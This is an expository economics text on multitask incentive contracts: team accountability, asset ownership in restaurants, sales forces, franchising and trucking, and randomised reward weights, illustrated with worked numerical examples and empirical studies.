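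*The economics of career concerns, part II* applies the reputation argument to government agencies. Officials have weaker incentives when their agency has several missions, especially if outsiders are unsure which ones it is pursuing, and such agencies get less autonomy as a result. Holmström and Milgrom similarly link weak incentives to strict rules, but in their work the incentives come from bonuses instead of careers.

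### Holding a team accountable

*Teams versus individual accountability* (Corts 2007) shows that shared accountability can correct a distorted measure. Two salespeople serve two customers, and each customer needs both selling and care. Selling and care are equally valuable, but a unit of selling effort raises recorded sales γ times as much as a unit of care. The firm can record only each customer's total sales.

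If each salesperson has one customer, one commission rate has to motivate both selling and care, and the salesperson does too much selling. The firm can instead have one person do all the selling and the other all the care, and pay both on both customers' sales. With γ = 2 and no noise, the firm pays the seller half the carer's rate, and both put in the ideal effort. One person still does each task, but two people's pay now depends on the luck in each customer's sales. Corts's formulas give the following surpluses, out of an ideal of 2.

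| Noise (r·σ²) | One customer each, γ = 2 | Team, γ = 2 | One customer each, γ = 5 | Team, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.24 | 1.14 |

Teams are better when the measure is badly distorted and not too noisy.

The opposite of Proposition 6 can also hold in Corts's model. If one customer's sales have no noise, the other's are too noisy to use, and γ = 2, the team produces a surplus of 1.00, compared with 0.90 when each salesperson has a separate customer. Nobody in this model works without a bonus, so a salesperson who has only the customer with noisy sales does nothing. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker on a fixed wage still does useful work, and each measured task has its own measure. An employer choosing between the two designs should first find out which model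 better describes its workers and measures.

In Thiele's model, a firm can remove distortion if it has as many distinct measures as tasks. Corts shows that, without risk costs, a firm with fewer measures can also do this by dividing the work so that there are at least as many distinct measures of each person's work as that person has tasks.

Real firms adapt pay to how they divide work. Corts cites Dunlop and Weil's study of US clothing manufacturers. Among those with traditional assembly lines, 98 percent used individual piece rates and none used group incentives. Among those with team production, 30 percent used individual piece rates and 80 percent used group incentives. These figures do not show which arrangement was more productive.

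Separating tasks has a further drawback if the bonus depends on the employer's promise instead of an enforceable contract. Ishihara (2016), in *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts*, studies this case with a single distorted performance measure that covers all the tasks. Dividing the tasks among several people reduces the misallocation of effort but makes the promises harder to sustain, so it is best only if the parties care enough about their future dealings.

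### The order of the choices

1. Find out whether different people can do the tasks. If speed and care belong to the same action, or doing one task makes the other much easier, leave the job whole and adjust the bonus or the measures.
2. If the tasks can be separated and people do useful work on a fixed wage, group them by how easy they are to measure. Give a strong bonus only for the group with good measures. The case for this is best when time moves freely between the tasks and the unmeasured ones are essential.
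3. If every available measure mixes several tasks, or people do little without a bonus, consider a team. Check that the gain from better-directed effort is larger than the cost of the added risk.
4. Have people share the same task if boredom or strain limits them more than time does, and if their results do not depend on the same luck.
5. Combine tasks in one job if pay cannot fall below a floor and one person has time for all of them, or if they call on the same talents and careers matter more than bonuses.
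6. Decide on outside activities after setting the bonus. Ban those that would take up too much time at that rate, then recalculate the rate, since a ban lowers it. Review the bans whenever measurement improves.

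## Deciding who owns the assets

A newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary, even if both write the same kind of article. The economist Oliver Williamson observed that independent contractors generally have "high-powered" incentives and employees have "low-powered" ones. This is puzzling because a firm could also pay its own staff by results. Holmström and Milgrom explain the difference by who owns the assets. In their definition, which follows Williamson's, a contractor works with their own assets and an employee works with someone else's.

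The asset can be a van, a restaurant or the goodwill of a group of customers. Today's work affects what the asset will be worth later, but that change in value is usually too hard to measure to put in a contract. Accountants mostly don't try to measure it either, and instead write assets down on a fixed schedule based on their original cost. The owner still gains or loses from the change, so ownership gives someone a reason to look after the asset even when a bonus can't be tied to its value.

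### Proposition 2

Suppose a manager runs a restaurant for a chain. The manager spends t1 hours a day on customers, which is worth B(t1), and t2 hours on upkeep, such as training staff and maintaining the kitchen. Upkeep raises the restaurant's future value by V(t2). The chain can measure the day's takings (after the cost of ingredients) with noise of variance σx², but it can't measure upkeep. Luck also changes the restaurant's value, with variance σv².

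Like the home contractor, the manager cares only about total hours and will willingly work some hours on a fixed wage. Proposition 2 of the 1991 paper also assumes that both tasks matter enough that a well-divided day on a fixed wage is worth more than the best possible day spent on either task alone.

If the chain owns the restaurant, the best contract is a fixed wage, because any share of the takings would lead the manager to abandon upkeep, as the home contractor abandoned care.

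A manager who owns the restaurant benefits directly from its upkeep, and without a share of the takings would spend too much time on upkeep and neglect the customers. In that case, the chain would do better to own the restaurant and employ the manager, who would then divide the hours as asked. The manager should therefore own the restaurant only if the manager's pay also depends strongly on output.

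The better arrangement depends on risk. An employee on a fixed wage bears none, so r, σx² and σv² don't affect the surplus from employment. A manager who owns the restaurant bears a risk cost of ½·r·(α²·σx² + σv²), where α is the manager's share of the takings. Without that cost, an owner who keeps all the takings would do what is best for both sides. An employee never does, because a fixed wage doesn't reward extra hours. The case for employment is therefore stronger when the manager is more risk averse (higher r), the asset's value is more uncertain (higher σv²), or the measure of output is noisier (higher σx²).

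The fixed-wage result depends on the assumption that the manager is indifferent between the tasks. With a more general cost function, an employee's best share need not be zero, but Holmström and Milgrom find that it is always smaller than a contractor's.

### The restaurant in numbers

We assume that the manager, like the home contractor, is willing to work 8 hours and has an effort cost of 12.5·(t1 + t2 − 8)² dollars, where t1 is hours spent with customers and t2 is hours spent on upkeep. An hour with customers is worth $50. Upkeep is worth V = 100·t2 − 6.25·t2² dollars, so the first hour adds about $94 to the restaurant's value and the eighth adds about $6. The next table leaves out risk.

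| Owner | Manager's share of takings | Hours with customers | Hours on upkeep | Total surplus ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 4 | 4 | 500 |
| Chain | All | 10 | 0 | 450 |
| Manager | 0 | 0 | 8 | 400 |
| Manager | All | 6 | 4 | 550 |

With risk, a manager who owns the restaurant spends 6α hours with customers and 8 − 4α on upkeep. The best share is

α = 300 / (300 + r·σx²)

and the surplus is 400 + 150·α − ½·r·σv². The chain's surplus from employing the manager is still $500. The following table changes risk aversion and the two kinds of luck, which it gives as standard deviations in dollars a day.

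| Risk aversion r | Luck in takings | Luck in restaurant's value | Best share if manager owns | Surplus if manager owns ($) | Better owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 550 | Manager |
| 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 0.86 | 522 | Manager |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.75 | 500 | Either |
| 0.005 | 200 | 50 | 0.60 | 484 | Chain |
| 0.005 | 100 | 150 | 0.86 | 472 | Chain |

In this example, the manager should own the restaurant only if the best share is above two thirds. As conditions get riskier, the best share falls gradually to that level or somewhat above it, then drops to zero because the chain should now own the restaurant and pay the manager a wage. Two similar restaurants can therefore have very different contracts.

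### Sales forces in electronics

Anderson and Schmittlein studied electronic component makers, many of which used employees to sell in some districts and independent representatives, who work on commission, in others. They compared these choices across product lines and territories. Among other things, they asked managers how far they agreed that individual salespeople's results were very difficult to measure fairly. According to Holmström and Milgrom, this difficulty was the best predictor of an employed sales force.

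Erin Anderson's *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985) covers 159 US sales districts of 13 manufacturers and has the same main finding. Employed sales forces were also more common where the job involved a lot of work besides selling. This fits an extended version of the model, in which an independent representative spends no time on a task that benefits only the manufacturer, such as promoting a product that will take years to catch on. The more that task matters, the stronger the case for an employee.

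Proposition 2 explains the main finding if the asset is customers' goodwill, but the finding could also arise because firms want to keep salespeople from selling rival products. Anderson attributes it to firms replacing commission with surveillance when they can't evaluate results. All three explanations predict the same correlation. Comparing districts where representatives had no rival products to sell would help, because a ban on selling them could not explain a correlation there. The studies also rely on managers' opinions of how hard measurement is, which may depend partly on the kind of sales force the firm already has.

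Holmström and Milgrom argue that ownership by an independent sales agency can be costly even if the agency is large enough to bear risk easily. For example, if the manufacturer also makes an effort that nobody can measure well, the manufacturer needs to keep some of the returns.

### Franchised and company-owned restaurants

Fast-food chains closely resemble the numerical example. When Holmström and Milgrom were writing, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and covered their costs from the remaining 90 percent or more. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay for either sales or profit.

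The comparison is useful because the restaurants are otherwise so similar. Proposition 2 explains both the franchisee's strong incentives and the manager's lack of any. One-task theory can explain only the franchisee's, since it implies that even a noisy measure should justify a small bonus for the manager.

If managers of company-owned restaurants have less reason to supervise closely, the chain may have to pay workers more to keep them diligent. Krueger (1991), in *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, estimated that assistant and shift managers earned 9 percent more in company-owned restaurants than in franchised ones, and full-time crew 2 percent more. These gaps are consistent with weaker supervision, but company-owned restaurants could also have hired somewhat better workers.

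Proposition 2 doesn't explain why the franchisee pays any royalty when risk is unimportant. Lafontaine and Slade (2013), in *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, review models in which the franchisor also has to work, by advertising the brand and policing other franchisees. If η and θ are the productivity of the franchisee's and the franchisor's effort, the franchisee's best share is

α = η² / (η² + θ² + r·σ²)

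With no risk cost and a franchisee three times as productive as the franchisor, the franchisee's share is 0.9. In all the studies reviewed, chains franchised less where the franchisor's contribution mattered more.

Like Prendergast's survey, their review is much less favourable to the predictions about risk. In five of seven studies, riskier conditions went with more franchising or more use of independent representatives, the opposite of what Proposition 2 implies. Lafontaine and Slade suspect that causation runs partly the other way, because franchisees know their local market and have good reason to respond to it, which makes their sales vary more. This is close to Prendergast's point about delegation. In *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice*, Allen and Lueck (1999) examined more than 4,000 North American farm contracts and found no support for risk aversion as the explanation of contract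 choice, but some support for models in which nobody minds risk and farmers can cut corners in several ways. Someone using Proposition 2 should therefore pay more attention to what can be measured than to how much people dislike risk.

Measurement itself needs some care, because studies of sales forces and of franchising seem to disagree about it. Sales-force researchers found that firms employ people when performance is hard to monitor. Franchising researchers mostly found that chains franchise when monitoring is hard, for instance when a restaurant is a long way from headquarters. Lafontaine and Slade reconcile them with a one-task model in which the firm sees both sales, with noise σ1², and a direct inspection of effort, with noise σ2². The best commission on sales is

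α = 1 / (1 + r·σ1² + σ1²/σ2²)

The commission falls when sales figures are noisier, which in practice means employing people, and rises when inspections are noisier, which means franchising. With r and σ1² both equal to 1, the commission is one third if inspections are as accurate as sales figures and one half if inspections are useless. Sales-force researchers had asked about sales figures, while franchising researchers had measured the cost of inspections.

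Chains also adjust their terms less finely than the formulas predict. Most offer every new franchisee the same royalty and fee, and differences between firms account for about 85 percent of the variation in these terms. Chains respond to local conditions mainly by choosing which restaurants to franchise. This resembles the jump between two arrangements in the example, though chains may use a standard contract because it is cheaper to administer.

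### Petrol stations with a second business

Many petrol stations also repair cars or run a shop. In *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice*, Slade (1996) used contracts between oil companies and their Vancouver stations to test whether a station's second business affects the operator's pay for selling petrol. In her model, the operator keeps all the profit from the second business, and the oil company decides how strongly to reward petrol sales.

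The model predicts weaker rewards for petrol sales when the petrol and shop businesses are more complementary. A station operator who keeps the shop's profit already wants motorists to stop, so the oil company has less need to pay for petrol sales. A high petrol commission also adds more to the operator's risk if bad luck hits both businesses together. In the teacher's case, by contrast, complementarity raised the best bonus because nobody rewarded the second task.

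Slade found, as predicted, that incentives for petrol sales were stronger at stations that repaired cars than at those with a convenience store, which complements petrol more closely. This is direct evidence that the contract for one task depends on the agent's other tasks, an effect that a one-task model can't include.

This pattern has a rival explanation. Repairing cars takes more skill and initiative than minding a till, and even one-task theory predicts strong incentives where the agent's effort matters more. Lafontaine and Slade use repair bays as a measure of how important the operator's effort is, and cite Slade's study among the evidence for that effect. Shepard (1992), in *Contractual Form, Retail Price and Asset Characteristics*, reports similar results for eastern Massachusetts, where oil companies used strong incentives and less direct control at stations whose equipment made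 hidden effort important. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare second businesses that demand equal skill but differ in how much they help petrol sales.

### On-board computers in trucks

The trucking evidence is stronger because the measurement of driving changed during the study. Long-distance drivers can speed and then take a longer break, but speeding wears out the truck. A driver who owns the truck pays for that wear, while a company driver does not. In the late 1980s, carriers began to install on-board computers that recorded speed, braking and fuel use. If ownership is a substitute for measuring care, these computers should have reduced the number of drivers who owned their trucks.

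Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, tested this with US census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent between the surveys. The surveys did not follow the same trucks, so Baker and Hubbard compared narrow segments of the market, such as long hauls of food in refrigerated vans from California. Driver ownership fell most in the segments that adopted the most computers. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the overall fall to the computers.

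Electronics firms used employees rather than independent agents when output was hard to measure, which makes it hard to set the right commission for an agent. Trucking firms used more company drivers once on-board computers measured how drivers treated the truck, because a driver could then have a reason to drive well without owning it. Poor measurement favored employment in the first case and better measurement favored it in the second, but both fit the theory because the first involves measuring output and the second involves measuring care of the asset.

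A growing market for return loads, or some other change, could have encouraged carriers both to install computers and to use company trucks. Baker and Hubbard therefore also used the type of cargo to predict adoption, since insurers and customers want closer monitoring of some goods for reasons unrelated to who owns the truck. The estimated effect was, if anything, larger. However, a simpler calculation that included all 3,676 segments gave a small effect that they could not distinguish from zero. They point out that nearly half of these segments had no owner-drivers in either year, so driver ownership there could not have fallen.

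Fuel use can help show whether the computers changed how people drove. Among long-haul trucks, those with trip recorders (the simpler kind of computer) went 0.29 miles further per gallon than those without if a company driver drove them, but only 0.13 miles further if the owner did. Better maintenance should have helped both groups about equally, so the gap suggests that the recorders led company drivers to drive more carefully. The evidence for the gap is fairly weak, because few owner-drivers had the devices.

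Different improvements in information can favour different owners. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied whether companies with goods to ship used their own trucks or hired a carrier. The monitoring features of on-board computers moved hauls towards companies' own fleets, while features that helped dispatchers coordinate trucks moved hauls towards hired carriers.

### Ownership, pay and freedom together

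Holmström and Milgrom (1994), in *The Firm as an Incentive System*, treat ownership, strong incentives and freedom from direct controls as complements, meaning that each is more valuable alongside the others. They therefore expect the three to go together in real contracts. An independent sales representative typically earns commission, has their own customers and may sell other firms' products, whereas often none of this is true of an employed salesperson.

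The four cases of the restaurant without risk show why. When the manager is an employee, the surplus is $500. Giving the manager all the takings alone lowers it to $450, and giving the manager the restaurant alone lowers it to $400, but doing both raises it to $550. A chain that tried one reform at a time would conclude that both were mistakes. Freedom belongs in the same package because strong incentives make it safer to relax the rules, as with the salesperson's side business.

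Finding the three together does not prove that they are complements. If some agents matter more than others, firms might give them more of all three, even if no instrument affected the value of another. A better test is to see whether the others change when one instrument changes for an outside reason.

Franchising is also an awkward case, because franchisees own their businesses and keep most of the revenue, yet Callaci (2018) describes their contracts as highly restrictive, with substantial control by the franchisor. The rules probably exist to protect the brand, which the franchisee doesn't own. A dirty kitchen in one town can put customers off the whole chain, and the franchisee bears only part of that loss. This broadly fits the logic of the 1991 model, but it means that a designer has to consider how much freedom to allow with each asset, rather than expect a contractor to be free of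 rules in general.

### The rival view: protecting specific investments

Many economists instead explain ownership as a way to protect investment. Suppose a supplier builds a machine that is useful to only one customer. Once the supplier has paid for it, the customer can demand a lower price, and a supplier who expects this problem, called hold-up, will invest too little or not at all. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this idea into a theory in which contracts can't cover every future decision and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, ownership should therefore go to the party whose investment most needs protecting.

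Proposition 2 does not depend on specialised investment, and it holds even if courts enforce contracts perfectly and contracts cover everything that anyone can observe. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had earlier linked firms to the difficulty of monitoring, but their theory became less influential as the hold-up view gained support. Holmström and Milgrom revived measurement as an explanation for firms without assuming that owners are better at monitoring workers.

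Evidence from retailing favours the measurement explanation. A chain's franchised and company-owned restaurants use much the same equipment, so specialised equipment can't easily explain why their managers are paid differently. In electronics, Holmström and Milgrom report that firm-specific training didn't predict that a company would employ its salespeople, although confidential information did. But Anderson, whose study they cite, concluded that her data generally supported a transaction-cost model, a family of theories that includes hold-up. She found that firms with complex, hard-to-learn products tended to employ their salespeople, whose knowledge of those products could be a specific investment.

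The measurement account is also likely to do well in these industries. Lafontaine and Slade note that researchers have tested hold-up theories mostly on the purchase of specialised inputs, where relationship-specific investments are large. One theory's success in its own setting is therefore weak evidence against the rival theory in the other setting.

Both accounts seem to be needed to explain who owns trucks. Baker and Hubbard attribute the benefit of driver ownership to careful driving, and its cost to bargaining rather than risk. An owner-driver can refuse a return load, and a dispatcher with no other truck nearby has little bargaining power. In 1987, owners drove 18 percent of trucks with trailers that rarely carry return loads, such as logging trailers, and 14 percent of the others. This contradicts the simplest hold-up prediction, that firms should own specialised equipment, because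 the trailers that rarely carry return loads are the more specialised ones. But the dispatcher's problem is still a brief case of hold-up, since an ordinary truck is temporarily the only one in the area.

Measurement problems and hold-up problems between two people don't explain why one firm owns so many assets. The employer in Proposition 2 could be a single person with one restaurant. Holmström (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, criticizes Hart and Moore's model on similar grounds and suggests that owning many assets lets a firm set the incentives of everyone who works with them. A chain can then keep one manager's bonus from undermining what it wants from another manager. Workers' freedom to leave limits how far the firm can abuse that power, which is one reason not to put all trade under a single owner.

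## Keeping the reward weights uncertain

In every scheme so far, the agent knows in advance how much each task will pay. A principal who measures several tasks can instead leave the agent unsure how much weight each will carry. Examiners keep their questions secret for a similar reason. A candidate who knew the questions would prepare only those answers, so secrecy makes studying the whole syllabus the safest plan. A scheme is called transparent if the agent knows the weights in advance and opaque otherwise.

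### From Bentham to the English hospitals

Jeremy Bentham recommended this kind of uncertainty for civil service examinations in his *Constitutional Code* of 1830. He argued that if learners could not know which part of the field the test would cover, aptitude would be "of equal necessity in relation to every part". Ederer, Holden and Meyer quote the passage at the start of their formal analysis of the idea, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018).

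Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, proposed something similar for the National Health Service in England, which had begun to give each hospital a star rating. In the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but learned exactly how it would assess them only about a week before the ratings appeared. Managers and others demanded more openness, and in the third year the new rating body published its list of targets in advance. Bevan and Hood thought that complete openness would invite gaming. They gave the example of a (probably apocryphal) Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. A manager who did not know whether the ministry would count tonnes or nails would have had to make a sensible mixture of sizes.

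They wanted only a little unpredictability, warning that managers who face too much of it may become fatalistic and treat the assessment as a lottery. Hood (1995), in *Control Over Bureaucracy*, had earlier described "contrived randomness" as one of four basic ways to control officials, along with competition, mutuality and review, and argued that each has worse side-effects the more a government relies on it. Talbot (2005), in *Central intelligence*, suggested that several inspectorates that don't coordinate closely might provide some of the same unpredictability.

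The behavior of American law schools is a more recent reason to keep the weights uncertain. The magazine U.S. News ranks the schools by a published formula, and Ederer and colleagues report that schools have cut full-time places to raise their median test scores and created make-work jobs for their own graduates. The magazine has said it intends to be less open about its methods.

### Why published rates fail

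Suppose that a hospital manager divides effort between shortening the wait for planned surgery (t1) and improving emergency care (t2). The health department can measure both, each with noise of variance σ². Some hospitals are strong in surgery and others in emergency care, in equal numbers, and only the manager knows which kind of hospital it is. If it is strong in surgery, the manager's effort cost is

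C = ½·(t1 + λ·t2)²

This is the home contractor's kind of cost, where only the total matters, except that an hour on the harder task tires the manager as much as λ hours on the easier one. At a hospital strong in emergency care, the λ multiplies t1 instead. The department wants balance, so its value is

B = (δ·smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

With δ = 1, only total effort matters to the department. As δ grows, the department's value depends more on whichever service the manager neglects. If δ is greater than λ, equal effort on both tasks gives the largest value net of effort cost.

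By the equal compensation principle, a manager strong in surgery works on both tasks only if emergency care pays exactly λ times as much as surgery. A manager strong in emergency care needs surgery to pay λ times as much as emergency care. The department can't tell which type a manager is, but it could offer both contracts and let each manager choose.

Ederer and colleagues prove that this never works with linear contracts. The contract meant for the surgery-strong manager pays more for emergency care, so it is worth more to the emergency-strong manager, who can earn the higher rate on the easier task. Likewise, the contract meant for the emergency-strong manager is worth more to the surgery-strong manager. If each manager chose the contract meant for them, the surgery-strong manager would do at least as well as under the other contract. That other contract is worth more to the surgery-strong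 manager than to the emergency-strong manager who chose it, so the surgery-strong manager would be better off than the emergency-strong manager. But the same argument with the roles swapped shows that the emergency-strong manager would be better off, which is a contradiction. Changing the fixed sums doesn't help, because an extra dollar of fixed pay attracts both managers equally.

If the department publishes linear rates, it can either let each manager do only the easier task, or get balanced effort from one kind of manager while the other kind drops the harder task. In the second case, it must pay the other kind extra to keep them from choosing the balanced contract too. When λ is exactly 1, equal rates leave managers willing to balance their effort, but as soon as λ rises above 1, even to 1.01, at least one kind abandons a task.

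### How a coin toss balances effort

Suppose instead that the department announces two pay schedules and says that it will toss a coin between them after the managers have done their work:

heads: pay = β + α·x1 + k·α·x2

tails: pay = β + k·α·x1 + α·x2

Here x1 and x2 are the two measured results, and k is a number between −1 and 1. If k is zero, only one of the results counts.

A manager who concentrates on surgery is paid well if the coin lands heads and poorly if it lands tails. If the manager is risk averse, an extra dollar is worth more on tails, which is also when an hour of emergency care pays most. Working on emergency care, the harder task, therefore insures the manager against low pay on tails.

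To find the manager's choice, let p be the weight that the manager gives to a dollar on heads and 1 − p the weight on tails. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the weights differ only because a dollar is worth more when pay is low. For a manager strong in surgery, the first-order conditions are

p·α + (1 − p)·k·α = t1 + λ·t2

p·k·α + (1 − p)·α = λ·(t1 + λ·t2)

The left side of each is what another hour earns and the right side is what it costs, first for surgery and then for emergency care. Adding them removes p:

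t1 + λ·t2 = α·(1 + k) / (1 + λ)

So risk aversion does not affect how hard the manager works in total. It does affect the division. With the preferences used throughout, the ratio (1 − p)/p equals exp(r × the difference in pay between heads and tails), and that difference is α·(1 − k)·(t1 − t2) on average. Solving the first-order conditions for the same ratio gives

exp[r·α·(1 − k)·(t1 − t2)] = (λ − k) / (1 − k·λ)

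The gap between the two efforts is smaller when the manager is more risk averse, the rate is higher, the tasks are closer in difficulty, or the two schedules differ more (lower k). If k is at least 1/λ, the schedules are so alike that the manager drops the harder task.

Take λ = 1.2, k = 0, r = 4 and α = 1. The first equation gives t1 + 1.2·t2 = 0.455. The second becomes exp[4·(t1 − t2)] = 1.2, so t1 − t2 = 0.046. The manager therefore chooses t1 = 0.231 and t2 = 0.186. At that point a dollar is worth 20 percent more on tails than on heads, which exactly offsets emergency care being 20 percent harder.

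The next table adds δ = 3 and σ² = 0.02, with unrelated noise in the two measures, and uses the best rates for each scheme. The payoff is the department's value minus what it pays.

| What the department does | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each hospital's strength and sets rates to suit | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.086 |
| Tosses a coin (k = 0, α = 0.78) | 0.192 | 0.133 | 0.061 |
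| Publishes the best pair of contracts | 0.108 for one kind, 0.284 for the other | 0.108 for one kind, 0 for the other | 0.045 |
| Publishes one equal rate for both tasks | 0.216 | 0 | 0.027 |

The coin toss recovers about two fifths of what the department loses by not knowing each hospital's strength. The risk from the toss lowers the payoff by only 0.001, because managers have protected themselves against most of it. Noise lowers the payoff by 0.024, because all the variable pay depends on a single result. A higher k would spread that noise over two results but make effort less balanced. Here the best k is very close to zero, and the payoff falls to 0.053 at k = 0.2 and 0.056 at k = −0.2.

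### When opacity wins and when it loses

The advantage shrinks quickly as the tasks become more unequal. In this table, the department chooses the best α and k under which both tasks still get done. Everything else is as before.

| How much harder the harder task is | Coin toss | Best published contracts | If the department knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.088 | 0.057 | 0.102 |
| 20% | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.086 |
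| 50% | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| 100% | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.040 |

In the last row, the department does better to let each hospital concentrate on its strength.

Ederer and colleagues prove that, if balance is valuable enough, the best opaque scheme beats every transparent linear one in three settings:

- The agent's private preference between the tasks is very weak (λ just above 1). Almost any uncertainty then produces almost equal effort.
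- The agent is very risk averse and the measures are very accurate. Doubling r to 8 and halving σ² raises the payoff from the coin toss in the 20 percent case from 0.061 to about 0.068, and leaves the payoff from published contracts where it was.
- Spreading pay over two measures would hardly reduce risk, either because there is little noise or because the same luck affects both. The department can then make the two schedules as different as it likes.

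As conditions approach any of these limits, the department does almost as well as if it knew each manager's strength.

A suitable transparent contract is better if any one of three conditions fails. If the agent has no private information, the department can set the rates that balance effort. If the agent isn't risk averse enough, the coin adds risk and the agent still puts no effort into the harder task. With k = 0 and α = 1 in the example, this happens when r is below about 0.4. If the department's need for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference (δ ≤ λ), specialization is efficient.

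The conditions on risk deserve some suspicion, given how poorly risk aversion explains real contracts. In most of the theory, a designer who overestimates r merely sets the bonus too low. Here the whole scheme depends on r, and a designer who overestimates it gets a lottery and no balance. (Hidden graders in AI training raise the same doubt.)

Keeping the weights uncertain also doesn't help with a task that nobody can measure, because only existing measures can be given a weight. It also doesn't stop tricks that raise a measure whatever its weight. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Many local health bodies met it by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. If a coin toss had decided whether that target counted, the trick would still have been worth doing, though for a smaller expected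 reward.

When there are many tasks, the principal can save on measurement by drawing a few at random and rewarding only those, as an examiner does with exam topics. In Ederer and colleagues' version, each agent dislikes one task out of n, and rewarding fewer tasks has the same effect as lowering k. The number drawn has to stay well below n, or agents will drop the task they dislike. With ten tasks and a disliked task 50 percent harder than the others, the principal must draw fewer than seven.

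### Commitment and discretion

Once the results are in, the department has a reason to cheat by skipping the coin toss and using whichever schedule costs less, because it has already had the benefit of the work. Ederer and colleagues find that the scheme still works despite this temptation. If the department picks the schedule at the same time as managers choose their effort, the only equilibrium is for it to pick each schedule with equal probability, as the coin would. If it picks afterwards, effort becomes even more balanced, because a manager who favours surgery makes it more likely that surgery will get the lower rate. In the 2014 version of Ederer, Holden and Meyer's paper, this discretion gives the department at least as high a payoff as the coin.

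This result weakens the case for secrecy. A department that always picks the cheaper schedule always pays the high rate on whichever result is worse. It could publish that rule and give managers the same incentives without relying on trust. The rule is not linear, so it is not one of the transparent schemes that opacity outperforms. Ederer and colleagues point out that for any coin-toss scheme, some non-linear published contract does better, but they set such contracts aside as too hard to describe and understand. That may be true of the best one, but "your weaker result counts most" seems no harder to explain than a coin toss. The department would need to put the two results on a common scale to tell which is worse.

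### Whether people respond as the model predicts

The prediction that random weights balance effort rests on theory, and the closest experiments vary something else. The best of them concern complexity. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025) studied warehouse workers who overlook parts of a complicated scheme. They call those parts opaque, though the workers could have worked out what they stood to earn. Ederer and colleagues use the word differently, for a scheme whose rules the agent knows perfectly without being able to know which weights will be drawn.

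The warehouse paid a bonus for speed relative to a target, and used workers' current speed to set their later targets. A worker who noticed this would slow down to keep later targets low. In the 2023 working paper by Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, a model of fully rational workers predicted that effort would fall by at least 5.5 percent. In a field experiment with 1,294 new employees, it fell by 0.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, it fell by 1.0 percent. The workers did respond to money, since their effort had risen by 12.5 percent when the firm first added a bonus with fixed targets to the hourly wage. In an online version, 44 percent of workers mentioned the effect on later targets when the scheme was simple, and 19 percent when it was complex.

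Complexity helped the warehouse because workers overlooked a reason to slow down. In an opaque scheme, they might overlook the reason to balance their effort. A manager who thinks only that "each task pays half the rate on average" behaves like someone who doesn't mind risk, and drops the harder task. Anyone who wants the insurance effect should therefore make the uncertainty very plain. Burying the weights in a long formula is likely to hide it.

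Random weights also differ from noisy measures because the risk they create grows with the imbalance between tasks, so the agent can reduce it by balancing effort. Noise in a measure adds the same risk however the agent divides effort, so a designer who makes the measures noisier adds risk without encouraging balance. The standard model predicts that, for a given contract, noise doesn't change effort, and Sloof and van Praag (2008) found this in a laboratory experiment reported in *Performance measurement, expectancy and agency theory*.

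The coin might work better than predicted. González-Jiménez (2024), who studies lottery-like pay, cites many findings that people give medium and large probabilities too little weight. If a manager gives the better of two equally likely outcomes less than half the weight, the worse one gets more than half, and the manager has a reason to balance effort even without much risk aversion.

### Fairness, legal challenge and learning

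At the best rates in the example, a manager strong in surgery expects variable pay of 0.149 on heads and 0.103 on tails for the same work. Some managers will accept this, but those who do well and lose the toss may feel cheated. Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) found in a laboratory experiment that failing to reward deserving workers harmed effort significantly more than rewarding undeserving ones. They studied mistaken appraisals, and an announced lottery might cause less resentment. Still, the risk of resentment is a reason to avoid a very low k, and especially a negative one, because a manager would then lose pay for good results on the task not chosen by the coin toss.

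Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who defend vague tax rules and contract terms because precise ones are easier to evade. But discretion after the fact is harder to defend in a public body. Bevan and Hood observe that giving regulators wide discretion conflicts with the ideal of government by rules, and that both sides of a target system have reasons to cheat. Independent evaluators can make promises more credible, though the English ones had only limited independence. A draw that an outside body conducts by a written procedure should be easier to defend than an official's choice, because the losers can check it. Secrecy is also politically hard to maintain. In the NHS, demands for openness led the rating body to publish its targets after two years.

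Agents can also learn the weights. If the weights leak in June, managers will spend the rest of the year on whatever counts, and if the department uses the same weights every year, managers will know them after the first. The department has to draw the weights afresh each year and keep them secret until the work is over. US job training programmes used a different remedy, replacing measures after people had learned to game them.

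Drawing the weights too often is also a mistake, because good and bad luck then average out. In the example with α = 1, one draw a year leads the manager to choose efforts of 0.231 and 0.186. If the department draws separately for each quarter's results, the efforts are 0.306 and 0.124, a gap four times as large. With monthly draws, so little depends on each one that the manager drops the harder task. For the same reason, random weights should have less effect on a large organization that pools the results of many managers than on one person with a large bonus at stake.

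### Questions to settle before hiding the weights

1. **Could two people do the work?** Ederer and colleagues assume that the job can't be split. If it can, two specialists on published rates avoid the problem.
2. **What do agents know that you don't?** Ask what you would pay for each task if you knew everyone's strengths. If you can already guess well, publish those rates.
3. **Would a published rule be enough?** Try paying most for the weaker result before trying a lottery.
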